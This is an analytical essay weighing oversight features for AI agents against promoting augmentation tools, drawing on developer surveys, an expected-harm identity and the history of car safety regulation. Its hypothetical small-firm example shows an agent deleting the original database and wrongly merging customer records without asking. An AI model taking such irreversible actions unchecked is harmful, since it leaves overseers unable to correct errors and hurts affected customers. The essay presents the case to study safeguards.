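# Adding safety features to dominant AI agents versus backing a rival way of working with AI

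## The two strategies and how each is meant to reduce harm

An autonomous agent is an AI system that works out and takes the many steps needed to reach a result the user describes, without a person deciding each step. It uses tools such as a web browser or a company database. In augmentation, the person keeps reasoning and deciding, and the AI system extends what that person can do, for instance by finding a relevant passage or pointing out a likely error.

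Either design can become a paradigm, a settled way of dividing work between person and machine. Companies then build products around it, users form skills and habits around it, and governments write rules around it. If agents become the dominant paradigm, people who want AI use to be safer can follow two strategies. Shaping means changing the dominant paradigm's safety properties from within, mostly by adding oversight features that let a person see, decide, stop or undo what the agent does. Contesting means raising the share of use that goes to a rival paradigm, here augmentation.

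The choice has become a practical one within about a year, first among programmers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026 and found that 59% used agents at work (*Agents on a leash*, 2026). In its larger 2025 survey, the figure was 31%. Most of the growth was in daily use, which rose from 14% to 37%. The share using only non-autonomous AI tools, the survey's closest measure of augmentation, fell from 37% to 16%. The exact size of these changes is uncertain because respondents to the annual survey choose to take part and are not a random sample, as Our World in Data notes in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used agents weekly in May to July 2026, though JetBrains sells such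 tools.

### One task in three designs

Suppose a firm with a dozen employees wants to move 4,000 customer records from an old database to a new online system. Two features of the records could cause errors in the move. Some customers share a name and address but are different people, such as a father and son. Some customers have also asked not to receive marketing, and staff recorded these requests in a free-text notes field.

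In the first design, the office manager gives the job to an agent and turns to other work. The agent exports the records, writes a short program that matches old fields to new ones, merges entries that look like duplicates and loads the result. Because the instruction was to replace the old system, it then deletes the old database. Twelve of the merges combine records belonging to different people. Marketing preferences also fail to carry over, because the new system has a separate consent box that is ticked by default. The manager hears about both problems from customers some weeks later, when the original records no longer exist.

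The second design adds oversight features to the same agent. The agent displays a plan and waits for the manager's approval before starting. The manager strikes out the line about deleting the old database, but leaves in the line about merging records with the same name and address because it looks sensible.

Once the work begins, the agent issues permission prompts, which are requests for the user to approve or reject one action before the agent carries it out. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case for a programmer, in which an agent stops midway through a task to request permission to run a command or modify the code. The office manager gets a dozen such requests and reads the first few closely. By the tenth, the manager may have approval fatigue, the drop in attention that comes with answering many similar requests. The product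 also has a checkpoint, a set point at which the agent stops for a person's review, after the first fifty records, but none of those records happens to include a father and son.

The firm can recover because the software created a rollback point, a saved state to return to, just before loading the records. When the first wrong merge comes to light, the manager uses it to restore the separate entries, but cannot unsend the marketing emails that went out in the meantime.

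In the third design, the manager moves the records using an augmentation tool. The tool shows the old and new fields side by side, lists 140 pairs of records that might be duplicates with the evidence for and against each, and highlights notes that look like customers' marketing preferences. The manager decides every pair and then loads the records. The father and son stay separate because the manager knows them both. The job takes two days, while the agent needed an afternoon. The manager also makes a mistake, merging two strangers into one customer when their attention slips after more than a hundred pairs.

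A rough test separates the third design from the other two. If the manager goes out to lunch, an agent keeps working, at least until the next prompt, while the augmentation tool sits idle. Wu and colleagues cite a finer scale, by Feng and colleagues, that sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The manager is roughly an observer in the first design, an approver in the second and an operator in the third. But pilot participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, and Wu and colleagues replaced the scale with a plain five-point rating of autonomy. Real products are also likely to blur the boundaries between the three designs.

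### An identity for expected harm

A simple identity makes it possible to compare the strategies:

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × s

N is the number of actions that agents take in some period. It measures exposure, the amount of risky activity, as miles driven do for road traffic. Each action has a chance p of being harmful. The catch rate, c, is the share of harmful actions that a safeguard stops, so 1 − c is the share that gets through. Those that get through each do an average damage of s.

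Shaping mainly raises c or lowers s. In the example, the approved plan prevented the deletion of the old database, which counts towards c. The rollback point didn't prevent the wrong merges, but it made them easy to repair, which lowers s. Contesting lowers N because the agent actions never take place when the manager does the move with an augmentation tool. The remaining term, p, depends largely on how well the underlying model interprets and carries out instructions, and therefore on the companies that train it.

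All the numbers in the following table are invented. They describe a group of firms whose agents take 100,000 actions a year, of which one in a thousand is harmful.

| Case | N | p | c | s | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | $200 | $10,000 |
| Shaping: better plans and prompts | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.8 | $200 | $4,000 |
| Shaping: rollback halves the damage | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | $100 | $5,000 |
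| Contesting: a fifth of actions move to augmentation | 80,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | $200 | $8,000 |

With these numbers, both kinds of shaping reduce harm more than contesting does. The rollback row assumes that half of the damage can be undone, whether or not anyone reads the prompts. The row for better plans and prompts depends on users' attention, because it assumes that the catch rate, c, rises from 50% to 80%. If tired users approve everything and c stays at 0.5, that row shows no gain, and contesting does better with its modest one. The benefit therefore depends heavily on what kind of safeguard produces c. Active safeguards, such as seat belts and permission prompts, work only if the user does something each time, while passive ones, such as airbags, work without the user. An agent account that has no power to delete anything would be a passive safeguard.

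The terms are also multiplied together, so growth in one can cancel progress in another. If agent use in the second row, where the catch rate is 0.8, grows to 250,000 actions a year, expected harm returns to $10,000. Shaping may even increase agent use, because users who get good oversight features may well hand over more work. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, which are roughly the qualities that good oversight features provide.

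The identity overstates the benefit of contesting in one respect, because it counts only harm from agents. People still do the work that moves to augmentation, and they make mistakes. At the starting point, each agent action carries an expected harm of 10 cents. Suppose a person with an augmentation tool causes 4 cents of harm for each equivalent action. Moving 20,000 actions then reduces harm by $1,200, not the $2,000 shown in the table. If people cause more harm per action than the agent does with its safeguards, moving the work increases total harm.

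A few very harmful actions can dominate the average, s, and a safeguard that stops most harmful actions may still miss those few. Which actions move away from agents therefore matters as much as how many. Taking away database deletions would do more good than taking away the same number of file searches.

### How far lock-in has gone

Lock-in occurs when users and makers keep choosing a technology because so many others have, even if a rival might serve them better. High adoption of agents alone does not prove lock-in, since people may choose agents because agents serve them best. The degree of lock-in also differs between kinds of use.

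Coding is furthest along. Programmers change products quickly. According to JetBrains, the share of developers using Anthropic's Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% in May to July, while GitHub Copilot's share fell from 29% to 21% within a year. But these were mostly moves from one agent to another, so they show weak attachment to a product and are little evidence of how attached developers are to working with agents.

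Even here, programmers limit what they let AI do. In the April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The site's annual survey of more than 30,000 people found similar caution. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users use coding agents, a figure that cannot be compared with the earlier 59% because the question and the base differ. Only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. Stack Overflow's fuller *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that just under 7% trust AI output for many tasks, including important work decisions, while 48% trust it when they can easily verify it.

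Developers who use agents still choose to do some work without them. Of the 203 agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 59% worked without one when that would be faster or easier, and 51% when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The second reason suggests that some people who already use agents still want augmentation, which matters for contesting.

AI use is less settled in office work. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two partner organisations in which 28% of US employees used AI of any kind at least weekly. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 and found that one in five delegate work to AI. Companies are adopting agents more slowly than individual enthusiasts. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a McKinsey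 survey of 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026 found 12% scaling up agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The software engineering figure is far below what developers report about their own use, presumably because a company can have many individual users long before it scales up agents.

Consumers hardly have an agent paradigm to be locked into yet. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) lists searching for information as the most common use of chatbots, at 42% of US adults in February 2026. Americans are also wary of delegating tasks to AI. When YouGov asked which tasks they would let AI do without human oversight, negotiating the price of a major purchase was among the most acceptable, at 28%. Such answers are a weak guide to what people will do once a convenient product exists, but they suggest that consumer habits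 are not yet fixed.

### Early or late, inside or outside

Debates about the two strategies often conflate whether someone acts before or after lock-in with whether they work inside or outside the dominant paradigm. The example of the car makes these questions easy to confuse, because its best-known safety features came from inside the paradigm when cars were already dominant.

Both the inside and outside strategies can be used early or late. A company can work from the inside early by building rollback into the first version of its agent, or late by adding it five years later, after a run of accidents. A foundation can work from the outside early by funding augmentation tools for household finances today, while few consumers use agents. If it funded augmentation tools for programmers in the same month, it would be acting late, because lock-in differs so much between fields.

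The line between inside and outside depends on who takes the steps, whatever a product's makers call it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on coding agents has converged on the single goal of more autonomy, and that it should aim instead to augment human strengths such as initiative and judgment. Their proposals include "control points", moments when the agent shows the user its options, such as a choice between two approaches, and the user can redirect it. Between these points, the agent keeps its autonomy over low-level actions. By the definitions used here, this is shaping, even though its advocates call it augmentation, because the agent still does the work and N does not change.

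Keeping the questions apart also helps in assessing the common argument that agents have already won, so the only sensible course is to make them safer. Starting late makes contesting harder, because a rival must overcome everything that keeps users where they are. It can also make shaping harder, if users have grown used to agents that never stop for approval. How much harder depends on the field, and in consumer use agents have not yet won.

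## How safety features were added to cars after the car had won

By the time the US government set its first safety standards for cars, the car had no serious rival. Albaum (2005) notes in *Safety Sells*, a history of the airbag, that in 1965 Americans had 79 million registered cars and 70% of workers commuted by car. Albaum was an insurance executive who sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which was a leading campaigner for airbags and supported the book. He does not claim to be neutral, but he draws heavily on surveys, court rulings and congressional records.

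### From the driver to the car

For decades, traffic police, driving instructors and safety associations blamed almost every crash on the driver. They wanted better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful driving, and they assumed that manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. In 1936, a conference appointed by President Roosevelt disagreed and asked manufacturers to change their designs voluntarily, but they ignored the request.

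Crash researchers eventually turned from studying what causes crashes to studying what injures the people in them. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to understand how, led a project at Cornell that helped Indiana's state police collect crash data. A 1952 report from this work linked most fatal rural crashes to people being thrown from the car. Most of those killed inside the car died from hitting doors, steering assemblies or windshields.

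Engineers could fix these faults without changing how anyone drove. Manufacturers began to install safer door latches in the mid-1950s and kept strengthening them. In one set of crash records from the period, doors came open in 43% of crashes involving cars built before 1956, but only 12% of those involving 1967 and 1968 models. These figures appear in Kahane (2015), *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates car safety.

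William Haddon, a public health doctor who became the first head of the federal safety agency, helped give this research a theory. He and a colleague described a crash as two collisions. The car hits something, and a moment later the occupant hits the inside of the car. The second collision injures the occupant, so a better car can protect people even in crashes that nobody could have prevented.

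Manufacturers had little commercial reason to act on the theory. Ford built its 1956 advertising around safety, and Chevrolet comfortably outsold it early in the model year. Many in the industry concluded that safety does not sell, although some Ford executives thought their sales would have been worse without the campaign.

Politics changed faster. Annual road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked manufacturers for neglecting what researchers already knew about the second collision. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. The scandal weakened the industry's opposition, and in 1966 both houses of Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. It required the government to set performance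 standards for all new cars. These specify the result a car must achieve in a test and leave the design to the manufacturer.

The first standards took effect on 1 January 1968 and were fairly easy to meet, because they mostly required equipment that manufacturers already fitted. Half of new cars had front lap belts by 1962, for example. All domestic cars from the 1966 model year had a new type of laminated windshield, which Kahane credits with cutting serious facial lacerations from windshields by 74%. Serious conflict began when regulators asked for equipment that manufacturers did not want to sell.

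### Belts, the interlock and airbags

Haddon brought the distinction between active and passive safeguards from public health. A passive safeguard, such as treating a city's water supply, protects people without their continued cooperation, while an active one, such as advice to boil water, protects only those who follow it every day. Haddon argued that passive safeguards work much better and should therefore have priority. By this test, a steering column that collapses on impact is a strong safeguard, and a seat belt is a weak one because people have to buckle it on every trip.

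Early evidence on belts supported Haddon. Observers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety watched more than 4,000 drivers of 1968 to 1971 cars and found that 16% of those in large metropolitan areas and 9% of those in small cities wore lap belts. Albaum describes several attempts to raise belt use.

| Method | What observers found |
|---|---|
| Television advertising, shown to half of 13,000 cable subscribers | No significant difference between the halves |
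| Warning buzzer and light, 1972 cars | 18% of drivers wore belts, against 16% in cars without the warning |
| Starter interlock, 1974 cars | 53% of drivers wore some kind of belt, against 27% in cars with the buzzer |
| Law with a fine, Victoria, Australia | 75% belt use in metropolitan areas |

The surveys covered different drivers and places, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Still, compulsion had a large effect, while persuasion and reminders had almost none.

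The starter interlock prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats fastened their belts. Regulators had not wanted it. They had been working on a rule to require passive restraints, which at the time mostly meant airbags, and had formally decided that a device forcing the user to act did not count as passive. Ford proposed the interlock as an alternative. After President Nixon met Ford officials in 1971, NHTSA included it as an option, according to Mashaw and Harfst's legal history of the agency, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*.

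In December 1972 a federal appeals court made the interlock far more important than anyone had planned. The court confirmed that the agency could require technology that was not yet fully developed. But it found the crash-test dummy too imprecise for an objective standard, because the neck was not flexible enough and there were no specific criteria for building the head. The ruling blocked the passive-restraint requirement and left the interlock in place, so manufacturers put interlocks in their 1974 models.

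Supporters estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, and the device did increase belt use. In one analysis of crashes in which a car had to be towed, people in 1974 cars were ten times as likely to be using the full restraint system as people in 1973 cars. But the public hated the interlock. By October 1973 the agency had received more than 400 letters about it, and estimated that over 98% opposed it. Many owners disconnected theirs, often with a mechanic's help. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to forbid the requirement, and the repeal became law in October. Congress also banned belt buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds and gave itself the power to reject future rules on restraints other than belts.

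The interlock was politically weak for several reasons. It slightly inconvenienced every driver on every trip, while the people it helped did not know they were about to crash. A faulty interlock, unlike a faulty belt, could leave a driver stranded in a car park, and members of Congress told such stories throughout the debate. The interlock also had few committed defenders. Most manufacturers had asked the agency to drop it, and even the amendment's strongest opponent in the House concentrated on protecting the future airbag rule.

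States later made belt use compulsory and the laws lasted, so compulsion was not the whole problem with the interlock. A belt law requires the same action as the interlock, but the car still starts if the driver ignores it. Police, rather than a machine that may be faulty, enforce the law on a few drivers at a time. These differences probably helped the laws last, as did another decade for people to get used to belts.

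The belt laws came partly out of the fight over airbags. Manufacturers had argued since the early 1970s that belts could save at least as many lives as airbags. Four General Motors engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31% of the victims and airbags alone 18%. An actuary at Allstate, an insurer that campaigned for airbags, criticised the method and the choice of crashes. The comparison also assumed that everyone would wear the belts, which the airbag's supporters doubted.

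General Motors sold some cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976, then stopped. The Reagan administration later cancelled the passive restraint rule, and the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004) describes the compromise that followed. In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole required passive restraints in 10% of 1987 models, rising in stages to all 1990 models. But the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. Manufacturers therefore had a strong reason to support belt laws, and most states had one by 1987.

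The requirement stayed in force, and many manufacturers first met it with automatic belts, which wrapped around occupants without their doing anything. These were cheaper than airbags but awkward and unpopular. Some also required occupants to fasten the lap belt themselves, so a safeguard that counted as passive still depended on the user, and people who felt protected by the automatic part forgot the lap belt.

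Airbags were hidden until a crash. The three big Detroit manufacturers sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. Buyers already wanted airbags by the time Congress required them in 1991. In the early 1980s, fewer than one in ten car buyers ranked safety as the most important feature, but about a third did in the late 1990s.

### Counting the lives saved

Kahane estimated how many people all these features saved. Since 1975, NHTSA had published 82 evaluations of individual standards and technologies. A typical one compared the last cars built without a feature to the first built with it, and calculated the percentage of deaths the feature prevented. Kahane combined these percentages with the government's records of fatal crashes.

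His worked example starts with 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes with other vehicles. Their cars have 1960 technology and none of them wears a belt. Steering columns that absorb energy reduce such deaths by 12.1%, which leaves 879. If all the drivers also wear three-point belts, deaths fall by another 42%, to 510. Airbags then prevent 25.3% of the remaining deaths, which leaves 381:

1,000 × (1 − 0.121) × (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.253) ≈ 381

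The three features together save 619 lives. Each percentage applies only to the people whom the earlier features failed to save, so the order of the features affects the split between them but not the total. Airbags account for 129 of the lives here because they come last.

In practice, the calculation works backwards from deaths, because crash records list only the people who died. Kahane took each death, noted which features the car had and whether the victim wore a belt, and removed the features one at a time in his model, starting with the newest. If 381 belted drivers died in cars with airbags, then by his estimate 510 would have died without the airbags, 879 without the belts as well, and 1,000 in cars with 1960 technology. The 619 survivors are an estimate, since nobody observes them directly.

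In the example, belts would save 369 lives if everybody wore them. At the 16% rate that observers recorded in large metropolitan areas, they would save about 59, roughly half as many as the steering column, which protects drivers without their having to do anything. Belts would save more lives than the column only if more than about a third of drivers wore them. This assumes that people who wear belts have the same kinds of crashes as those who don't. If belt wearers are more careful drivers, the required share is higher.

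Kahane estimated that all the features together saved 115 lives in 1960, when a few people used lap belts, and 27,621 in 2012, with a total of 613,501 over the whole period. The sharpest rise came between 1984 and 1988, when the annual number went from 4,835 to 11,292. State laws suddenly led millions of people to wear belts that had been in their cars for years, while the cars themselves changed little.

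Seat belts, an active safeguard because people must put them on, account for 15,485 of the lives saved in 2012, more than all the other features combined. By then 86% of people wore them. Frontal airbags, which are passive, account for 2,930. This complicates Haddon's preference for passive safeguards, because an active safeguard can save far more lives than passive ones if something outside the device keeps use high.

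### How much would have happened anyway

The total is based on the assumption that, without the features, cars would have stayed as safe as they were in 1955 and nobody would have worn a seat belt. Mashaw and Harfst find this hardly plausible. They also argue that most of the decline in the death rate had other causes. The rate fell from about 4.6 car and light truck occupant deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to 0.82 in 2012. Kahane's figures imply that it would have fallen to about 1.86 without any of the features, so roughly 73% of the decline would have happened anyway. Roads and emergency medicine improved, fewer people drove drunk, and the mix of drivers changed.

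The other 27% understates the features' effect. If they had been the only change, the rate would have fallen from 4.6 to about 2.0, which is 68% of the actual decline. That 68% and the earlier 73% add up to more than 100% because each is calculated as if its cause had acted first. Kahane's own comparison is more useful. Between 1960 and 2012, the features alone would have reduced the risk per mile by 56%, and everything else alone would have reduced it by 57%.

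It is unclear how much credit the law deserves for these features. Drawing on an earlier version of the NHTSA study, Mashaw and Harfst note that manufacturers had introduced all 18 of the life-saving car technologies linked to standards before those standards took effect, and that 14 were already in at least half of new cars. But this doesn't prove the standards were unnecessary, because manufacturers may have acted in anticipation of them. Energy-absorbing steering columns, for instance, arrived in the 1967 models, after Congress had passed the safety act and shortly before the standard came into force.

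The law seems to have had less influence on the adoption of electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels automatically when a car starts to skid. NHTSA issued its rule in 2007 and estimated that stability control in all light vehicles would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. But manufacturers already planned to fit it in 71% of vehicles by the 2011 model year, so the agency credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives. Even that may be too high, because it assumes that manufacturers would have stopped at 71%, and Ford had already announced that it would fit stability control in all its vehicles. About 98% of existing systems already met the new technical standard.

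Mashaw and Harfst see this rule as typical of what NHTSA had become. In its first decade the agency lost six of the ten court cases about its safety standards. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which was hard to supply when hardly anyone used it yet. The same courts readily supported recalls, in which a manufacturer must repair a defect in cars it has already sold. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely moved from making rules to ordering recalls. When it returned to rule-making around 2000, it mostly required what manufacturers were already doing.

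This shift probably mattered for safety, because recalls address a small part of the problem. A government survey attributed only 2.4% of crashes to the condition of the vehicle, and not all of those involved a manufacturing defect. In one econometric study that Mashaw and Harfst cite, a recall reduced accidents in the recalled model by about 10% on average, but recalls cannot add airbags to cars designed without them.

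The legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputes that NHTSA retreated from rulemaking. He told Congress in 2013 that the agency had continued to issue a substantial number of rules after its defeats in court, and that recalls had not risen in response. By his own count, however, the average fell from 49 final rule documents a year in 1967 to 1976 to 19 a year in the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules is a poor measure of their effect. Their argument is stronger on this point, because a rule that 98% of existing systems already satisfy counts the same as one that forces a new technology onto the market.

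Airbags are the best evidence that government pressure mattered. After General Motors withdrew its airbags in 1976, no manufacturer offered them in the US until Mercedes-Benz did in 1984, the year of Dole's rule. Buyers came to want airbags only after regulation had helped put them in showrooms. Mashaw and Harfst themselves conclude that deferring to the industry's timetable may well have led to avoidable deaths.

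### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

The economist Sam Peltzman raised a more radical objection in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). A safety feature reduces the harm a driver can expect from a crash, so drivers may respond by driving faster or less attentively. In the harm identity, the feature lowers s, the average damage, but the driver's response raises p, the chance that an action is harmful.

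Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the federal standards and used it to project later rates without them. Actual death rates were no lower than the projection. He concluded that drivers' responses had cancelled out virtually all the benefit. His time-series data also suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians were dying, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful.

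Kahane's method is poorly suited to detecting this effect. Several of the evaluations behind it compare how people fare once a crash has happened, or compare deaths in one type of crash with deaths in another. If drivers of safer cars had more crashes of every type, these comparisons could miss most of the extra harm.

Later researchers have mostly rejected Peltzman's strong claim. John Graham and Steven Garber reanalysed his data in 1984 and found that the result depended heavily on the form of the statistical model. Plausible alternative models showed that regulation saved lives. In 1981, Leon Robertson compared cars that were on the road in the same years, some built before the standards and some after. The regulated cars had fewer occupant deaths, without an offsetting increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

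Belt laws provide a cleaner test because they changed behaviour in different states at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used this variation in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) and found that greater belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that it made people drive less carefully. But the reduction was considerably smaller than NHTSA's estimates, which suggests that Kahane's total is too high.

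Some drivers take more risks when they feel safer. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in 2007 that NASCAR drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, though not enough to cancel the reduction in injuries. Racing drivers gain much more from speed than commuters do, so the effect on ordinary roads is probably weaker.

Kahane's long series also makes a complete offset unlikely. Between 1983 and 2012, safety features roughly halved the risk per mile. If drivers had fully compensated, all other factors combined would have had to make driving about twice as dangerous. Instead, those factors made it slightly safer. Better roads and medicine could be hiding a partial offset, but probably not a complete one.

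### Why it was possible to make cars safer

Regulators could count the harm. Road deaths are hard to overlook, and since 1975 the government has kept a census of fatal crashes that records the car and whether the victim wore a belt. Injury data also helped evaluators identify features that sounded sensible but did not work. In the 1980s, some General Motors cars had windshields with a plastic inner layer meant to prevent cuts. Among drivers in crashes in two states, 4.38 of every 100 in these cars had bleeding injuries, compared with 3.76 of every 100 in similar cars with ordinary windshields. Much of the harm from AI agents is less visible. The small firm that wrongly merged its customers' records might never have found out if nobody had complained.

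A federal mandate meant that no manufacturer had to bear the cost of safety alone. It also helped spread safety features beyond the expensive cars where they usually appeared first. But the largest gains required state laws on behaviour too, and the mandate did little to protect people outside the car or to slow the growth of driving.

It also helped that, although cars changed a great deal between 1960 and 2012, a frontal crash still threw the driver towards the steering wheel. Kahane reports that the effectiveness of belts, frontal airbags and stability control remained quite constant in follow-up studies. Evaluators could therefore spend years collecting crash data and still have a result that applied to the cars on sale. By contrast, a company can replace the model behind an AI agent several times in that period.

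The slow replacement of cars delayed the benefits. In 1975, seven years after the first standards, safety features were preventing only about 9% of potential occupant deaths. In 2012, every new car had stability control, but only 20% of the cars on the road did. However, slow replacement also let evaluators compare old and new cars on the same roads for years, and a feature built into a car usually stayed there for as long as someone drove it. The maker of an agent can give every user a new safeguard overnight, but can remove it just as quickly.

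## What car safety features left out, and what contesting the car achieved

Almost everyone saved by car safety features was inside a car. Kahane credits the features with saving 613,501 people from 1960 to 2012, and 610,566 of them were in cars or light trucks. The other 2,935, about one in 200, were pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists whom drivers avoided hitting thanks to better brakes or stability control.

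Part of this imbalance arises because Kahane's study covers only vehicle features, which leaves out motorcycle helmets, speed limits and road design. But most of it comes from the features themselves, since belts, airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns don't protect a pedestrian hit by the car. Only features that prevent the crash can protect people outside the car, and even those mainly helped occupants. Better brakes and stability control saved 1,844 lives in 2012, 103 of them outside the car.

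People outside vehicles, including motorcyclists, made up 20% of traffic deaths in 1996 and 38% in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026). The share would have risen anyway because fewer occupants died, but the number of deaths outside vehicles also grew, from a little over 8,000 in 1996 (implied by Kahane's count of occupant deaths) to 14,781 in 2024.

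Oversight features for AI agents could leave a similar gap. In the small-firm example, the customers who received unwanted marketing emails had no prompt to answer and no undo button.

### Safer miles, but many more of them

The harm identity separates the risk of each action from the number of actions. Kahane's estimates allow a similar split for driving.

| | 1960 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
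| Estimated occupant deaths without the safety features | 28,298 | 49,214 | +74% |
| Share of those deaths that the features prevented | 0.4% | 56% | |
| Actual occupant deaths | 28,183 | 21,696 | −23% |

By 2012 the features were preventing 56% of potential deaths, yet actual deaths had fallen by only 23%, because Americans were driving far more. Kahane's figures imply how much more. Over the same period, everything other than the features reduced the risk per mile by 57%. Potential deaths could rise by 74% despite that improvement only if the number of miles roughly quadrupled. The change in actual deaths is then approximately:

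4 × 0.43 × 0.44 ≈ 0.76

The 4 is the growth in miles driven, 0.43 is the share of the risk per mile that remained after changes in roads, medicine and drivers, and 0.44 is the share of that remaining risk that the safety features did not remove. Multiplied together, they give about three quarters of the number of deaths in 1960.

By this arithmetic, if driving had only doubled, about 11,000 occupants would have died in 2012 instead of nearly 22,000. That probably overstates the benefit of driving less. In *Traffic Fatality Reductions*, the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans (2014) notes that extra miles tend to be safer than the average of earlier ones, for instance when people drive further on interstate highways. The benefit therefore depends on which driving is cut, and the same is true of cutting back on agents.

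The years 2007 to 2011 show how much exposure can matter. Occupant deaths fell by 26%, after staying at around 32,000 a year for two decades. Potential deaths fell by 20%, which Kahane attributes to less driving, especially of the riskiest kind. Improvements in the safety features reduced deaths by about a further 8%.

Kahane's potential deaths are hypothetical, however, and he doubts the public would have tolerated them. If cars had stayed as dangerous as they were in 1960, people might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some might have stopped driving on weekend nights. Besides saving lives, the safety features may therefore have taken the place of some limits on driving.

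More recent figures show the same tension. TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) reports that the death rate per mile was 4% lower in 2025 than in 2015, but Americans drove 7% more, so 3% more people died. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths of all road users at 36,640 over about 3.32 trillion miles of driving, or 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

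Traffic deaths fell by 2.5% in the first half of 2026, to 16,750, even though miles driven rose by 0.8%, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

### The contest over the street

Half a century before airbags, Americans argued about how much cars should be allowed to endanger other people. Historian Peter Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* describes city streets before 1920 as places where people crossed wherever they wished and let their children play. Law and custom gave everyone a right to the street. Juries usually sided with pedestrians against motorists, and a New York traffic judge said in 1923 that nobody had an inherent right to drive a car. When cities began painting crosswalks in 1915, most pedestrians ignored them.

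In Cincinnati, this argument led to a vote on the design of the car itself. According to Cincinnati Magazine, the city tried a compromise in 1917, limiting cars to 8 miles per hour in the business district and 15 in residential districts, and restricting pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks. Motorists generally ignored the limits, and deaths continued to mount. In June 1922 a group of residents announced a petition to require every car in the city to have a governor, a mechanical device that would limit its speed to 25 miles per hour. Voters rejected the proposal in 1923 by 92,427 to 14,012.

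The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, while the supporters' entire budget of $1,392.66 came from one local manufacturer. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council also opposed the measure. But the margin of more than six to one probably had other causes too. The rule would have applied in only one city, so opponents could warn that it would shut out every visitor whose car had no governor. They also pointed out that a driver could defeat the device by coasting downhill in neutral.

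The governor was a feature inside the car, so by the definitions used here its supporters were shaping the car rather than contesting it. Unlike most of the features Kahane later counted, it would have protected people outside the car as well as inside. It would also have restricted every driver on every trip, as the starter interlock did in 1974, and it proved just as unpopular, even though its supporters acted before the car became dominant.

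The car industry also wanted to change how people thought about traffic deaths. Norton quotes Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, who warned that bad publicity about casualties could bring "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. Hayes wanted to persuade city people that streets were for vehicles. Motoring interests, which began to call themselves "motordom", campaigned to change laws, social norms and engineering standards. By 1930 they had largely succeeded, and traffic engineers aimed to keep cars moving by restricting other users or rebuilding streets. Over the next four decades, cities adapted to the car.

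Norton argues that this outcome was neither a natural result of technological progress nor the choice of a democratic majority. The Cincinnati vote complicates the second claim, because a large majority did side with motorists. But they voted on one device in one city, not on whether to give up their right to walk in the street, and one side of the campaign had five times as much money as the other.

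The new rules probably also influenced whom later safety features protected. Once pedestrians were expected to keep out of the way, road safety could mean making cars safer for the people in them. The campaign helped create lock-in, since anyone who wanted to walk or take a streetcar had to do so in a city increasingly built for driving.

### Protest and street design in the Netherlands

The Dutch contested the car's dominance after it was established. An article in the magazine Asterisk traces the change to 1971, when more than 3,300 people died on Dutch roads, including over 400 children. The country's road death rate was then 15% higher than the United States'. Bereaved parents and civil society groups formed a movement, Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder"), and worked with planners on new street designs.

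One result was the separated cycle track, which keeps cyclists away from fast cars. Another was the *woonerf*, or living street, where bends and trees force drivers to slow down and share the space with pedestrians and cyclists. The oil crisis of the mid-1970s helped by making driving more expensive. Change came one neighbourhood or city at a time, and progress stalled in the 1980s after early success.

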